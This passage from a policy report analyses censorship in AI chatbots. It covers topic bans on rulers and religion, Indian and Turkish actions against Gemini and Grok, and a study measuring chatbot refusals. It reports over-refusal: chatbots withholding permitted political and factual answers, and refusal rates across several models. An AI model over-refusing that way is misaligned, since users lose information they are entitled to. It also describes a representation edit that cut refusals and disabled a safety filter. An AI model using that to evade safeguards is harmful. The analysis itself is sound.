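The study covers only the removal of posts, so it could not measure the effect of blocked websites, banned keywords, arrests or self-censorship. The boldest critics may never have posted. Criticism of the censors also disappeared throughout the period, so censors restricted at least one viewpoint. Other researchers disagree about what matters most. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, discusses this account alongside an earlier finding that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

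The chatbots in Liu and colleagues' experiment allowed less criticism than censors appear to have allowed in 2011. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers err toward refusing because they risk punishment for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. China's government has also tightened its control of the internet since 2011, which could explain some of the difference.

Both studies show how a rule can apply equally to all opinions and still benefit those in power. A ban on organising barely hinders a government, which can act through its ministries, police and broadcasters, but it does hinder opponents, who have only one another to rely on. A test that swaps praise for criticism would miss such a ban, because the chatbot would refuse both requests.

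### Who gains when a chatbot says nothing

The same problem arises when a chatbot refuses to discuss elections or leaders at all. If the Ostranian chatbot will not discuss any candidate for president, its silence can favor the president even though it treats every candidate alike. Voters already know the president from nightly television, while a challenger may depend on people looking her up. If the state also runs the television stations, the chatbot's silence leaves the president's account of events largely unopposed. Silence about a ruling family works similarly, since official media already praise the family and the chatbot withholds criticism that is hard to find elsewhere. Kagan made the general point in her *Reed* opinion that a ban on a whole subject may be an attempt to give one side an advantage.

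In February 2024, an Indian minister accused Google's Gemini of breaking Indian law in its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. In March, weeks before India's general election, Google said it was restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer there. Worry about mistakes is enough to explain the policy, even though the timing looks suspicious, because Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would limit such answers ahead of the American elections. Users could also still look up the candidates on Google Search, so the restriction did less harm to Indian voters than it would have done where the state controls most sources of news.

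An auditor should check what the rule counts as part of the banned topic. A developer might classify the government's record as information and the opposition's plans as politics. Two more matched prompts would reveal this: "What has the government done about bread prices?" and "What does the opposition propose to do about bread prices?" If the chatbot answers only the question about the government, the supposed topic restriction favours one side.

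A rule can also favour one side because of who gets to make exceptions. In *Vidal v. Elster*, the man who wanted the trademark argued that people consent more readily to flattery than to mockery, so a rule requiring the named person's consent works against critics. The Court accepted that a neutral-looking law can discriminate in practice but did not think this one did. The rule also restricted him little, because he could sell his shirts without registering the slogan. A chatbot that needed a minister's permission before writing about the minister would be far more restrictive, since a user who asked for a poem about the minister might not get one.

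Some topic bans are nevertheless defensible. Kagan would relax the usual suspicion when there is no "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot". A chatbot that sends users to the electoral commission instead of telling them when polling stations close suppresses no idea and prevents a mistake that could stop someone from voting. A rule against naming the victims of sexual offences protects people whoever is in power. France bars the publication of new opinion polls on election day and the day before, but the ban is short and applies whichever candidate is ahead. None of these justifications applies to an indefinite ban on discussing the head of state, which covers the conduct of the person with the most power.

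A company under pressure to protect a ruler may compromise by having its chatbot refuse to discuss him, and OpenAI's Model Spec, read literally, leaves room for this. Refusal is better than propaganda because it doesn't give users false beliefs, but it still gives a ruler who mainly wants to avoid criticism most of what he asked for. If the company is worried that its chatbot will appear to take sides in an election, it can adopt a narrower rule that stops the chatbot from recommending a candidate but lets it tell users what each one has done and proposes to do.

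## Are rules that protect religion and morals cultural or political?

A ban on insulting God is harder to classify than a ban on discussing the head of state, which protects one powerful person. Millions of believers may sincerely want the ban on insulting God, even if a government also finds it useful. Whether such a rule is cultural or political depends largely on what it makes the chatbot do.

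### Four forms of respect

A chatbot can show respect for religion in four ways, which cost the user very different amounts.

| What the chatbot does | Example | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Observes etiquette | Adds "peace be upon him" after Muhammad's name | Nothing |
| Avoids gratuitous insult | Gives the dates of Muhammad's life without adding a joke about him | Nothing the user asked for |
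| Declines to depict or mock the sacred | Refuses to write a satirical sketch about Jesus | A form of expression |
| Declines to report doubt, dissent or minority belief | Refuses to explain why some people leave Islam | Facts and arguments |

Following etiquette and avoiding gratuitous insults are ordinary localization, while refusing to report dissent fails the fact test. Refusing to mock is harder to classify because it limits what users can express, but they may still be able to make the same point another way.

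An auditor can test whether such a rule is cultural or political by asking for the same criticism in civil language. If a chatbot won't write a sketch mocking the Trinity, the Christian doctrine that God is three persons in one, but will write a sober essay calling the doctrine incoherent, its rule protects believers' feelings. If it refuses the essay too, the rule bans disagreement.

A rule that protects religious feelings can easily expand to ban disagreement with the religion. A devout Christian may find a polite argument that Jesus never rose from the dead more painful than a mocking cartoon. If offence is judged by how upset believers are, the rule will eventually cover the argument too.

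### What the UN Human Rights Committee accepts

The UN Human Rights Committee considers laws against showing disrespect for a religion incompatible with the Covenant unless they ban only advocacy of religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence, which Article 20 requires states to prohibit. Even then, such a law may not favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers, and the state may not use it to punish criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine.

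The usual reasoning is that people have rights and religions do not. Humanists UK, which campaigns to repeal blasphemy laws, makes this argument in *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024), welcoming a report in which the UN Secretary-General reaffirmed the position. A sketch about the Trinity takes no right away from a Christian, but a leaflet urging employers to sack Christians might.

The Covenant also lists public morals among the aims that can justify limits on expression, but the UN Human Rights Committee says such limits must rest on "principles not deriving exclusively from a single tradition". A government therefore could not stop a chatbot from explaining how to make wine merely because Islam forbids alcohol. It could cite drunk driving or liver disease, since people of any faith can weigh those reasons, but it would still have to show that the ban was necessary.

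Religion Dispatches' *United Nations Affirms the Human Right to Blaspheme* reads the rule as excluding laws that defer to one faith. It also describes blasphemy disputes as conflicts between claims of conscience, not only between free speech and faith. Atheists have consciences too, so a law that protects the majority's convictions may stop others from expressing theirs.

The single-tradition rule's main weakness is that the Committee gives so little argument for it. The world's morals come from many traditions, but that doesn't show that a nearly uniform society is barred from protecting its own. *Justifying Blasphemy Laws* (Cox, 2020) examines public morals as a possible basis for such laws. The best reply to this objection is the ban on discrimination, since no society is completely uniform and a law based on the majority's faith weighs most heavily on people who don't share it. The rule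 also limits secular governments, because the Committee mentions social and philosophical traditions alongside religious ones. For example, a state could not silence a preacher just because the sermon offended secular liberals.

### Two rulings from Austria

The European Court of Human Rights has been more permissive. Austria punishes people who disparage religious doctrines or objects of veneration in a way likely to cause "justified indignation", and the Court has twice upheld the law's use.

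In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by six votes to three, Austria's seizure of a film that portrays God as senile, Jesus as feeble-minded and the Virgin Mary as lustful. An art cinema in Innsbruck had planned to show it in 1985, but the Catholic diocese complained and a court ordered the seizure the day before the first showing. The European Court said believers must tolerate the denial of their faith and even the spread of hostile doctrines. But it held that a provocative attack on what they venerate can violate respect for their religious feelings, which it treated as part of freedom of religion. It said speakers should therefore avoid "gratuitously offensive" expression that adds nothing to public debate. Because Europe has no common view of religion's place in society, the Court left Austria some discretion, known as a "margin of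 appreciation". It also gave weight to the region's large Catholic majority.

The main criticism is still that of the three dissenting judges. They wrote that the Convention contains no right to protection of religious feelings, and that freedom of religion includes the freedom to criticise other people's religion. They did not want officials deciding which speech contributes to progress. They would have allowed limits on violent and abusive attacks on a religious group, but this film was for paying customers aged 17 or over, and the cinema's announcement had warned them what to expect.

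Their argument is even stronger for a chatbot, because only the person who asked for a satirical sketch sees it. The majority held that wide advertising had made the screening public enough to cause offence, and that reasoning doesn't easily extend to a private answer that nobody advertises.

*E.S. v. Austria* (European Court of Human Rights, 2018) concerned a woman who had given seminars on Islam at an institute of the right-wing Freedom Party. She said that Muhammad "liked to do it with children", referring to accounts that he married Aisha when she was six and consummated the marriage when she was nine. The Austrian courts used those ages but fined her €480, finding that she had accused him of a general sexual preference for children without evidence. The European Court unanimously found no violation of her right to freedom of expression. It called her remarks value judgments without a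 sufficient factual basis and accepted that they could stir up prejudice and threaten religious peace.

Bougiakiotis (2018), discussing *E.S. v Austria*, objects that the European Court of Human Rights has never convincingly explained why freedom of religion protects believers' feelings. The judgment also took its requirement of a factual basis from defamation cases, so it reads as though the Court were protecting the reputation of Muhammad, who died in 632.

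More seriously, the Court agreed that her remarks could only have aimed to show that Muhammad was not "a worthy subject of worship". (Muslims revere Muhammad but do not worship him.) But arguing that the founder of a religion does not deserve reverence is a way of denying the religion, and the Court says believers must tolerate such denial. A chatbot that followed the ruling could report Aisha's age, but it is unclear whether it could write an essay for a user arguing that the marriage discredits Muhammad as a moral example.

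The best defence of the ruling is that a party hostile to Islam was advertising the seminars to young voters as basic information about a minority's religion, which is a good reason to watch for incitement. Prosecutors did charge her with inciting hatred, but the court convicted her only of disparaging religious doctrines.

### A governor and a verse

In September 2016, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, a Christian of Chinese descent, was governor of Jakarta and seeking another term. He told an audience of about 100 people that they might not vote for him because others were misleading them with a verse of the Qur'an. The verse warns Muslims against taking Jews and Christians as *auliya*, which can mean allies, friends or leaders.

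According to a legal analysis by Indonesia at Melbourne, a University of Melbourne blog, witnesses who had attended the speech noticed no blasphemy at the time. The outrage followed a YouTube video whose transcript reportedly left out one word, which made Purnama seem to call the verse itself misleading. The Indonesian Council of Ulama, a body of Muslim scholars, then declared that voting for a Muslim leader was obligatory and that accusing scholars of deceit on this point insulted them and the Islamic community. Hundreds of thousands of people protested to demand Purnama's imprisonment.

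Purnama lost the election in April 2017. Three weeks later a court sentenced him to two years in prison for blasphemy, although prosecutors had asked for a suspended sentence on a lesser charge. According to BenarNews' *Court Convicts, Sentences Jakarta Governor to 2 Years on Blasphemy Charge*, the judges ruled that the case had nothing to do with politics. Human Rights Watch (2017) concluded that the authorities had used the law to destroy his political career.

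The dispute was about whether Muslims may vote for a Christian, which was an election issue, though the judges may have been sincere. They accepted that Muslims disagree about what *auliya* means and called such differences a blessing from God, but still punished Purnama for linking the verse with deception. This is hard to reconcile with the UN Human Rights Committee's position that blasphemy laws must not punish criticism of religious leaders.

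The case doesn't neatly fit the definition of political censorship as protecting those in power, because Purnama held office and many of his accusers did not. The law mainly protected religious leaders with political influence. A company therefore can't assume that a blasphemy rule is harmless just because the ruling party gains nothing from it. If a user in Jakarta asks whether the verse forbids voting for a Christian, a respectful answer sets out the competing readings. A chatbot that gave only the Council's reading would tell voters to reject a candidate because of his religion.

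Indonesia has since replaced the article used against Purnama as part of a new criminal code, which took effect on 2 January 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Disobedience by Statute* (2026). The new article drops the vague terms "abuse" and "defamation", targets hostility and incitement instead, and cuts the maximum sentence from five years to three, according to Bagir's *Half-hearted Progress* (2023). But it still protects religions as well as people. Another article sets a sentence of up to two years in prison for publicly inciting someone to become non-religious. A student who asks a chatbot for the case for atheism is not inciting anyone in public, but a cautious company might still make the chatbot refuse. The code also left in place older provisions against "deviating" from established religions, which Bagir sees as a continuing threat to minorities.

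### A question about gay rights

Governments usually defend laws against "promoting" homosexuality as protecting morals or children. Russia banned such "propaganda" aimed at minors in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in 2022. Albergotti imagines that under a law of this kind, a ChatGPT user who asks about gay rights might receive a message saying that the request violates local law.

A user who asks about gay rights may want to know whether gay sex is legal, why some countries allow same-sex marriage, or how to write to a legislator asking for reform. Only the letter would promote gay rights. If a chatbot applied a ban on promotion by giving all three requests the same refusal, it would also withhold information that the ban doesn't cover, including information that could keep the user out of prison.

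The letter is political speech because it asks the government to change a policy. A law against promoting homosexuality also restricts a viewpoint, since people may still condemn homosexuality. In *Fedotova v. Russia* (2012), the UN Human Rights Committee applied the single-tradition rule and found for a woman whom a Russian court had fined for displaying posters near a school, including one that read "Homosexuality is normal". The European Court also ruled against Russia's propaganda laws in *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), although it defers to states on religious insult.

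A localized chatbot could still use reserved language about sex and explain why many local religious scholars consider homosexual acts sinful, provided it also reported that other people disagree. If the government says it is protecting children from sexual content, an auditor can test this claim by requesting two equally chaste love stories, one about a man and a woman and the other about two women. If the chatbot refuses only the story about the women, sexual content is not the reason for the refusal.

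### Is secular neutrality neutral?

Believers have good reasons, including accuracy, to want something different from a standard American chatbot. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred part of the ablutions before Muslim prayer, which no school of Islamic law teaches. General models can also invent sayings of Muhammad that a believer might act on.

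Another reason is that ridicule of the sacred can hurt more than secular people tend to realise. After a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued that many Muslims felt the injury personally because they model their lives on him and feel close to him. She thought secular law recognises this injury poorly because it treats religion as a set of beliefs that people choose. But she doubted that courts could repair the injury, since the law tends to reflect the majority's sensibilities.

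The broadest argument is that secular neutrality is itself a position. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic AI models and tools from Qatar, gives an example in which a user asks whether to keep away from parents who disapprove of the user's lifestyle. The sample reply supports keeping away for the sake of mental health and adds that the user owes nobody access to their life. Fanar's filter labels the reply safe but culturally misaligned. The label is defensible, because the reply assumes an individualism that many people, religious or not, would reject. A better reply for many users would discuss reconciliation and duties to parents. But a filter that blocked every suggestion of distance would endanger someone whose parents were violent or planning a forced marriage.

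The argument is right that a secular chatbot has a viewpoint, but it doesn't follow that a state should choose the replacement. A chatbot that will help write both a sermon and a critique of it leaves users more choice than one that will write only the sermon, although preferring choice is a moral position too.

### Assistants built for believers

Kadous and colleagues built Ansari, an assistant for Muslims who choose to use it. It has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023. Its developers publish its standing instructions, which place it in the Sunni tradition and require it to search Islamic texts before citing them. The instructions also require it to present the main scholarly positions fairly, without declaring one legitimate position correct or describing a minority opinion as mainstream.

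In May 2026 Ansari led the public ranking for IslamicMMLU, a test of about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, with 94.2%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 93.8%. Ansari also leaned towards the Shafi'i school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, despite its instruction not to take sides. On another test, it challenged questions based on a false premise 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. These results are good evidence of Ansari's knowledge and resistance to false premises, but they don't show how it treats a user who has stopped believing.

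Even if Ansari treated such a user one-sidedly, that would not be censorship in this report's sense. A Catholic bookshop does not have to stock atheist books, and Ansari's users can read its rules. The answer is different when a state decides which religious assistant people may use or what it must teach.

Malaysia's NurAI is closer to the state. *Malaysia Builds the World's First Shariah-Aligned AI*, published by its maker, Zetrix, describes a Shariah Supervisory Board and calls mainstream models "shaped by secular perspectives". Bernama's *Malaysia Launches NurAI, World's First Shariah-Compliant LLM Application* (2025) reports that the deputy prime minister said at the August 2025 launch that NurAI understood manners, preserved the law and upheld Muslims' cultural dignity. His description does not separate etiquette from legal restriction. The Sun Malaysia's *Zetrix AI to promote use of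 NurAI to global Muslim population* reports that NurAI would start in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brunei, where most Muslims follow the Shafi'i school, and cover other schools later.

The government's Islamic affairs department has also signed a letter of intent with Zetrix to develop Shariah certification standards for AI, TechNode Global reported. A voluntary certificate would help believers choose an assistant, but making it compulsory would let officials decide which religious views an AI may present. Zetrix lists the Indonesian Council of Ulama among its collaborators, so one test would be to ask NurAI about the verse in Purnama's case.

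The maker of Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat describes it as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage" in The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025). The project began at a government agency that also regulates technology, and Gizmodo relays Bloomberg's suggestion that the chatbot may comply with Saudi censorship requests. Independent tests of Humain Chat and NurAI are hard to find.

More is known about Fanar's filter. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) describe training it to score each answer separately for safety and for fit with Arab culture. They drew the cultural topics from answers that Fanar's users had flagged, which are a better source than a government ministry. On the benchmark's cultural ratings, the filter's scores differed from those of human raters by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the raters' scores differed from one another (0.80).

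That result does not show that the raters represented Arabs in general, and the researchers deliberately set aside differences within Arab societies to focus on contrasts with the West. For the training data, four AI models rated each answer's cultural fit and only the lowest rating counted, so a single model could mark an answer down. This filter could easily mark down an Arab dissenter's opinion as Western.

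The cultural score also covers too much. It includes religious sensitivity and the representation of minorities, but also legal, political and geopolitical issues. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models suit Arab users, similarly selects prompts using a definition of "Arabic cultural safety issues" that includes sensitive political topics. Organisations that use FanarGuard can set their own threshold for the cultural score. But a school that raised it to block jokes about Muhammad might also block criticism of a government, and could not tell from the score which kind of offence had triggered the block. Separate scores for religion and politics would let the school block the jokes without also blocking the criticism.

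## When is public order or misinformation a pretext for silencing criticism?

A government can cite religion, public order or misinformation as its reason for restricting a chatbot. It might argue, for example, that an answer could start a riot or deceive voters. Any of these reasons can be a pretext. But riots and deception do happen, so a company can't dismiss the reason just because the rule also suits the government.

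In 1994 the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged Hutu listeners to kill Tutsi and broadcast the names of people to hunt down. In 2013, before riots that killed about 60 people in the Indian district of Muzaffarnagar, residents shared a video that seemed to show Muslims murdering two local Hindus but was old footage from Pakistan.

Fakes have also been used in elections. Two days before Slovakia voted in 2023, a fake recording spread online in which the party leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the result. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary. Nobody has shown that the Slovak recording changed the outcome, but voters had little time to learn that it was fake.

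### Thresholds meant to isolate real harm

Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement but does not define it. In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted the Rabat Plan of Action to help courts and lawmakers decide what counts as incitement. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (OHCHR, 2013) sets out the plan's six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime.

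Suppose a killing in Ostrania has raised tension between two communities. A popular preacher uses a chatbot to write a leaflet urging his followers to burn the minority's shops that night, and hands it out. A student asks the same chatbot whether the police protected those shops during the last riot.

| Factor | What a court examines | The preacher's leaflet | The answer to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
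| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Tension is high | Tension is high |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Thousands follow him | She has no following |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite (carelessness is not enough) | He wants the shops burnt | She wants information |
| Content and form | How provocative and direct the words are | They call for arson | They report what the police did |
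| Extent | How public the speech is and how far it reaches | A large congregation | One reader |
| Likelihood | Whether there is a reasonable probability of harm, and how soon | His followers could act tonight | Very little |

The tension is the same for both, so a government that cites only the tense situation has addressed one of the six factors. A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, so it will seldom meet the threshold until someone publishes it. But the threshold applies to what a state may punish as a crime, and a company can refuse to write the leaflet even if it falls well short of that.

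The Rabat plan deals with hatred, not falsehood, so it offers little help with a faked recording, but the three-part test still applies. A rule against passing off a realistic fake as genuine targets the deception and leaves room for obvious satire. A rule against "false information about the government" would also catch accusations that officials deny but later turn out to be true.

Legal experts meeting in Sicily in 1984 tried to stop governments from interpreting "national security" and "public order" too broadly. Under the resulting *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (UN Economic and Social Council, 1985), a state may cite national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or independence against force or the threat of force. Local or isolated threats to law and order don't qualify. The principles also forbid using national security as "a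 pretext for imposing vague or arbitrary limitations".

The principles' definition of public order is much looser. It includes "the sum of rules which ensure the functioning of society", which could cover almost anything. The principles partly offset this by counting respect for human rights as part of public order, and by requiring parliaments, courts or other independent bodies to supervise the officials who enforce it. Although they are not a treaty, the principles give detailed guidance on interpreting one.

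### Six signs of a pretext

Governments rarely admit to using a restriction for anything but its stated purpose, so an outsider has to compare what a government did with what it would probably have done if its stated reason were the real one. Six signs suggest that it was not:

- *The rule covers harmless criticism.* A government that only wants to prevent riots loses nothing by exempting a calm essay about the budget. Careless drafting can have the same result, so it matters whether the government narrows the rule once someone points out the problem.
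- *It misses equal harm from the government's allies.* A false rumour is just as dangerous when a supporter spreads it. The Rabat experts described a seemingly pervasive pattern in which states left real incitement unpunished while persecuting minorities under vague incitement laws.
- *Its key terms have no definition.* Officials can then decide what a term means after seeing who said what. Any rule about a new technology will be vague in places, but not necessarily in the words that determine what it forbids.
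- *It follows an embarrassment.* The timing may show what prompted the rule. This is the weakest sign, because scandals also expose real gaps in the law.
- *The offended party decides.* A minister who judges whether an answer about the minister is harmful has an interest in finding that it is.
- *Nobody can appeal.* A government with good evidence has little to fear from showing it to a judge. In an emergency officials may have to act first, but they can still allow an appeal afterwards.

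Lenience towards allies is the most informative sign of a pretext, since a sincere government has the least reason to show it. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires comparable cases involving allies and critics. An auditor should not simply add up the signs, because some share a cause. Vague terms and excessive breadth often come from the same bad drafting, so finding both may be little more evidence of a pretext than finding one.

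### India's advisory after an answer about Modi

In February 2024, Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar called a fairly mild answer from Google's Gemini unlawful. According to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*, Gemini replied that Prime Minister Narendra Modi "had been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". Chandrasekhar had one reasonable complaint to draw on. PTI's *Is Modi fascist?* (2024) reports that a journalist had alleged bias because Gemini gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Google told Business Standard that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on political topics.

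A week after Chandrasekhar's accusation, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), not to permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms also needed the government's explicit permission to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI to Indian users. The ministry said it issued the advisory because platforms were neglecting their existing legal duties. Chandrasekhar also said it would help shield AI companies from liability, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024), a research group.

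One clause addressed a real harm by asking for permanent labels or identifiers on AI-made material that could be used as misinformation or a deepfake. Labelling a faked recording as AI-made does not stop anyone from criticising the government.

The clauses on permission and bias do badly on the checklist. Every chatbot makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could describe all of them. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, notes that the advisory never clearly defined the term. The rules that Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking don't mention bias, as Prateek Waghre of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Scroll.in. Shortly before a general election, companies would have needed permission from the government whose leader Gemini had just embarrassed.

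There is some evidence that the Indian government was more lenient towards chatbots that were friendlier to it. Scroll.in cites a report that Indian chatbots imitating Hindu deities praised Modi, criticised his opponents and sometimes condoned violence. Condoning violence is much closer to a threat to public order than anything in Gemini's answer. The Internet Governance Project says Krutrim, an Indian chatbot, attracted less attention than Gemini even though its answers were full of errors. Chandrasekhar said startups would not need permission, although the advisory made no such exception. The comparison is only suggestive, because Google is far larger than the makers of these chatbots and a government could reasonably start with it.

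On 15 March, after people in the industry warned that the permission requirement would stifle innovation, the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped it but kept the wording on bias and elections. A government with a settled plan to control what chatbots said about Modi would probably have defended the requirement for longer than two weeks, so the episode looks more like an angry reaction that officials turned into a bad rule. Even so, a company that has just heard a minister mention the criminal code has good reason to make its chatbot say less about the prime minister.

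### Turkey's orders against Grok

The Turkish case began with a real lapse in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered some questions about political and religious figures with obscenities after an update reportedly loosened its safety filters. Turkish news site Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* describes two orders that followed. One was a ban on Grok that nobody implemented. The other, on 9 July, blocked 50 posts from Grok's account on X. X deleted some of them and hid the rest from users in Turkey. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Grok stayed available there and that a statement in its name promised to remove inappropriate posts.

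The prosecutor's office gave its reason as Grok's "offensive statements regarding Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet", according to Bianet. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) also reports that the authorities cited laws against such insults. The court, however, cited national security and public order, two of the grounds in Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law. Obscenities about a president involve no force or threat of force, so they do not meet the Siracusa definition of a threat to national security. A Turkish official could defend the order by saying that Article 8/A also covers preventing crime and that insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, but the order would then depend on the insult law that the European Court of Human Rights criticised in *Vedat Şorli*.

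*Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, a report by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), suggests why courts use a security law in such cases. Politicians, senior officials and businesspeople used to get unwelcome reports blocked under a different article that protected personal reputations. After Turkey's Constitutional Court annulled that article, they began getting them blocked in the name of national security.

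Other orders against Grok fit this explanation better than the July order. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The posts concerned alleged misconduct, such as a deputy minister's relative getting a civil service job without the required examination. A December 2025 order targeted reports of alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister. That order also covered posts by an opposition member of parliament who had asked about the share dealings, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. An allegation about share prices does not endanger Turkey's territory or independence, and if it is false, the deputy minister can sue.

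İFÖD also found that none of the 1,388 decisions under Article 8/A from 2020 to 2025 applied the Constitutional Court's test, which allows a block only when content is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. After police detained Istanbul's opposition mayor in March 2025, the authorities blocked 985 accounts on X. Two of them had no followers, so it is hard to see how they could have caused disorder.

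Some appeals against blocking succeed. A website for hiring tradespeople got a block lifted in five days, and the Constitutional Court of Türkiye ruled for a news site that the authorities had blocked over a single article. But Wikipedia stayed blocked for two and a half years before the same court ruled in its favour, and İFÖD reports that lower courts reject nearly all objections. An auditor should therefore check whether the law allows appeals and whether they succeed while the information still matters.

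İFÖD campaigns against these orders, and it counts what the courts blocked but not the similar pro-government posts they left alone. Its evidence of favouritism is therefore weaker than its evidence that the orders lack reasons, which others can check because İFÖD identifies many decisions by number. For the July posts, only the security label was a pretext, since the prosecutor openly admitted to protecting the president and the Prophet from insult. For the misconduct allegations, a pretext is by far the best explanation.

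### China's stability clause and Vietnam's fakes

The stated aims of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, include protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. Article 4 bans advocating terrorism and promoting ethnic hatred, which most countries also restrict. It also bans content "harming the nation's image" or "undermining national unity and social stability", in the wording of a common English translation.

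The clause on the nation's image is not a pretext, because the government has stated its aim in writing. It still fails the three-part test, since a country's image is not on the list of legitimate aims. Someone who looks only for pretexts can therefore miss censorship that a government openly admits to.

Social stability is different because it could mean preventing riots. But the Measures do not define it, and regulators decide whether a company has complied. Users can report a service that breaks the rules, but the Measures describe no independent appeal for users who think a chatbot has wrongly withheld something. Chinese chatbots have also withheld facts that threaten nobody, such as a correct answer about Wei Jingsheng, which would have been very unlikely to cause a riot.

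Vietnam's government has prosecuted critics living abroad, accusing them of using AI to make deceptive fakes. The accusation should be taken seriously, because a realistic video of a minister confessing to bribery could mislead people as the Slovak recording did. The government could prove it by identifying each fake and showing what is false in it, and could limit punishment to those falsehoods. But Article 117 of the Penal Code, which Vietnam often uses against critics, is far less precise. It punishes spreading material against the state, including "distorted" information about the government, usually with five to twelve years in prison. It could cover a genuine recording with hostile commentary. Prosecutors who rely on Article 117 therefore don't need a fake to convict a critic, and the accusation about AI may serve mainly to justify the case to the public.

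### Can a chatbot's refusals reveal the motive?

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) looked for political motives behind models' refusals rather than behind government actions. They tried to separate safety refusals from political censorship by removing the political content from a request and checking whether the model still refused.

The researchers began with 3,600 prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. For the other half, an AI model took requests thought to be sensitive in China and adapted them to six countries. One of these is a request for a plan to help American protesters regroup if the authorities arrest their leaders. GPT-4o then extracted each prompt's topics, and the researchers put them into a standard question, "Can you answer questions about …?"

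For both versions, they calculated the refusal rate as the share of complete refusals among all answers, excluding irrelevant or nonsensical ones. "Susceptibility" is their term for the relative drop in this rate from the original prompts to the topic questions. GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7.0% of the topic questions, so its susceptibility is 1 − 7.0/37.4, or about 81%.

| Model | Refused the original (%) | Refused the topic question (%) | Susceptibility (%) |
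|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 | 0.9 | 97.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0 | 2.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7 | 4.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4 | 7.0 | 81.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5 | 7.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 26.7 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8 | 11.8 | 54.2 |

Yadav and colleagues interpret these numbers in two incompatible ways. Their introduction treats a drop in refusals as a sign of censorship, because it suggests that the politics alone had caused the earlier refusals. Later they count the remaining refusals as censorship, because the topic question contains nothing harmful to refuse. Llama 3.3 70B censors the most of the seven models by the first measure and the least by the second.

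The drop is weak evidence because the rewriting removes the task along with the political content. "Write a leaflet telling people to burn down the mosque" would become something like "Can you answer questions about mosques and arson?" A model that refuses only for safety reasons would refuse the leaflet and accept the question, but a model that avoids politics might do the same.

The remaining refusals are slightly better evidence, but a censored model could agree to answer questions about Tiananmen and then deflect the first question. Some of the figures are also fragile. Llama 3.1 8B gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 87% of the topic questions, so its 26.7% figure is based on only the other 13%. The DeepSeek model was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, so it is a poor guide to the models DeepSeek builds from scratch.

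A second experiment kept the wording of the prompts but altered how two small models represented them internally, so that a simple classifier could no longer tell political prompts from other sensitive ones. Refusals fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B. This is stronger evidence that political content triggers refusals, although the edit may also have damaged the models' ability to recognise harm. The same edit made a separate safety filter, Llama Guard 3, stop working altogether.

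Even proof that political content triggers a model's refusals would not show the developer's motive. A developer may make a model refuse political questions because a ministry demanded it, because its lawyers fear a defamation suit, or because an earlier version got election dates wrong. The refusals could look identical in all three cases.

### Judging effects instead

Some would conclude that outsiders can't observe motive and should judge only a rule's effects. Members of a government may support the same rule for different reasons. A Turkish investor who can't find reports about a deputy minister's share dealings has lost the same information whatever the judge's motive, and a sincere official can silence as much criticism as a cynical one. The UN Economic and Social Council text gives this view some support by requiring any assessment of whether a limit is necessary to rest on "objective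 considerations".

Courts can sometimes infer a government's motive. In *Kavala v. Turkey* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had detained the philanthropist Osman Kavala in order to silence him. Part of the evidence was that his indictment came about three months after speeches by the president and echoed their accusations. But the Court had a full case file and plenty of time, while a platform that receives an order from Turkey's regulator under Article 8/A has four hours to comply.

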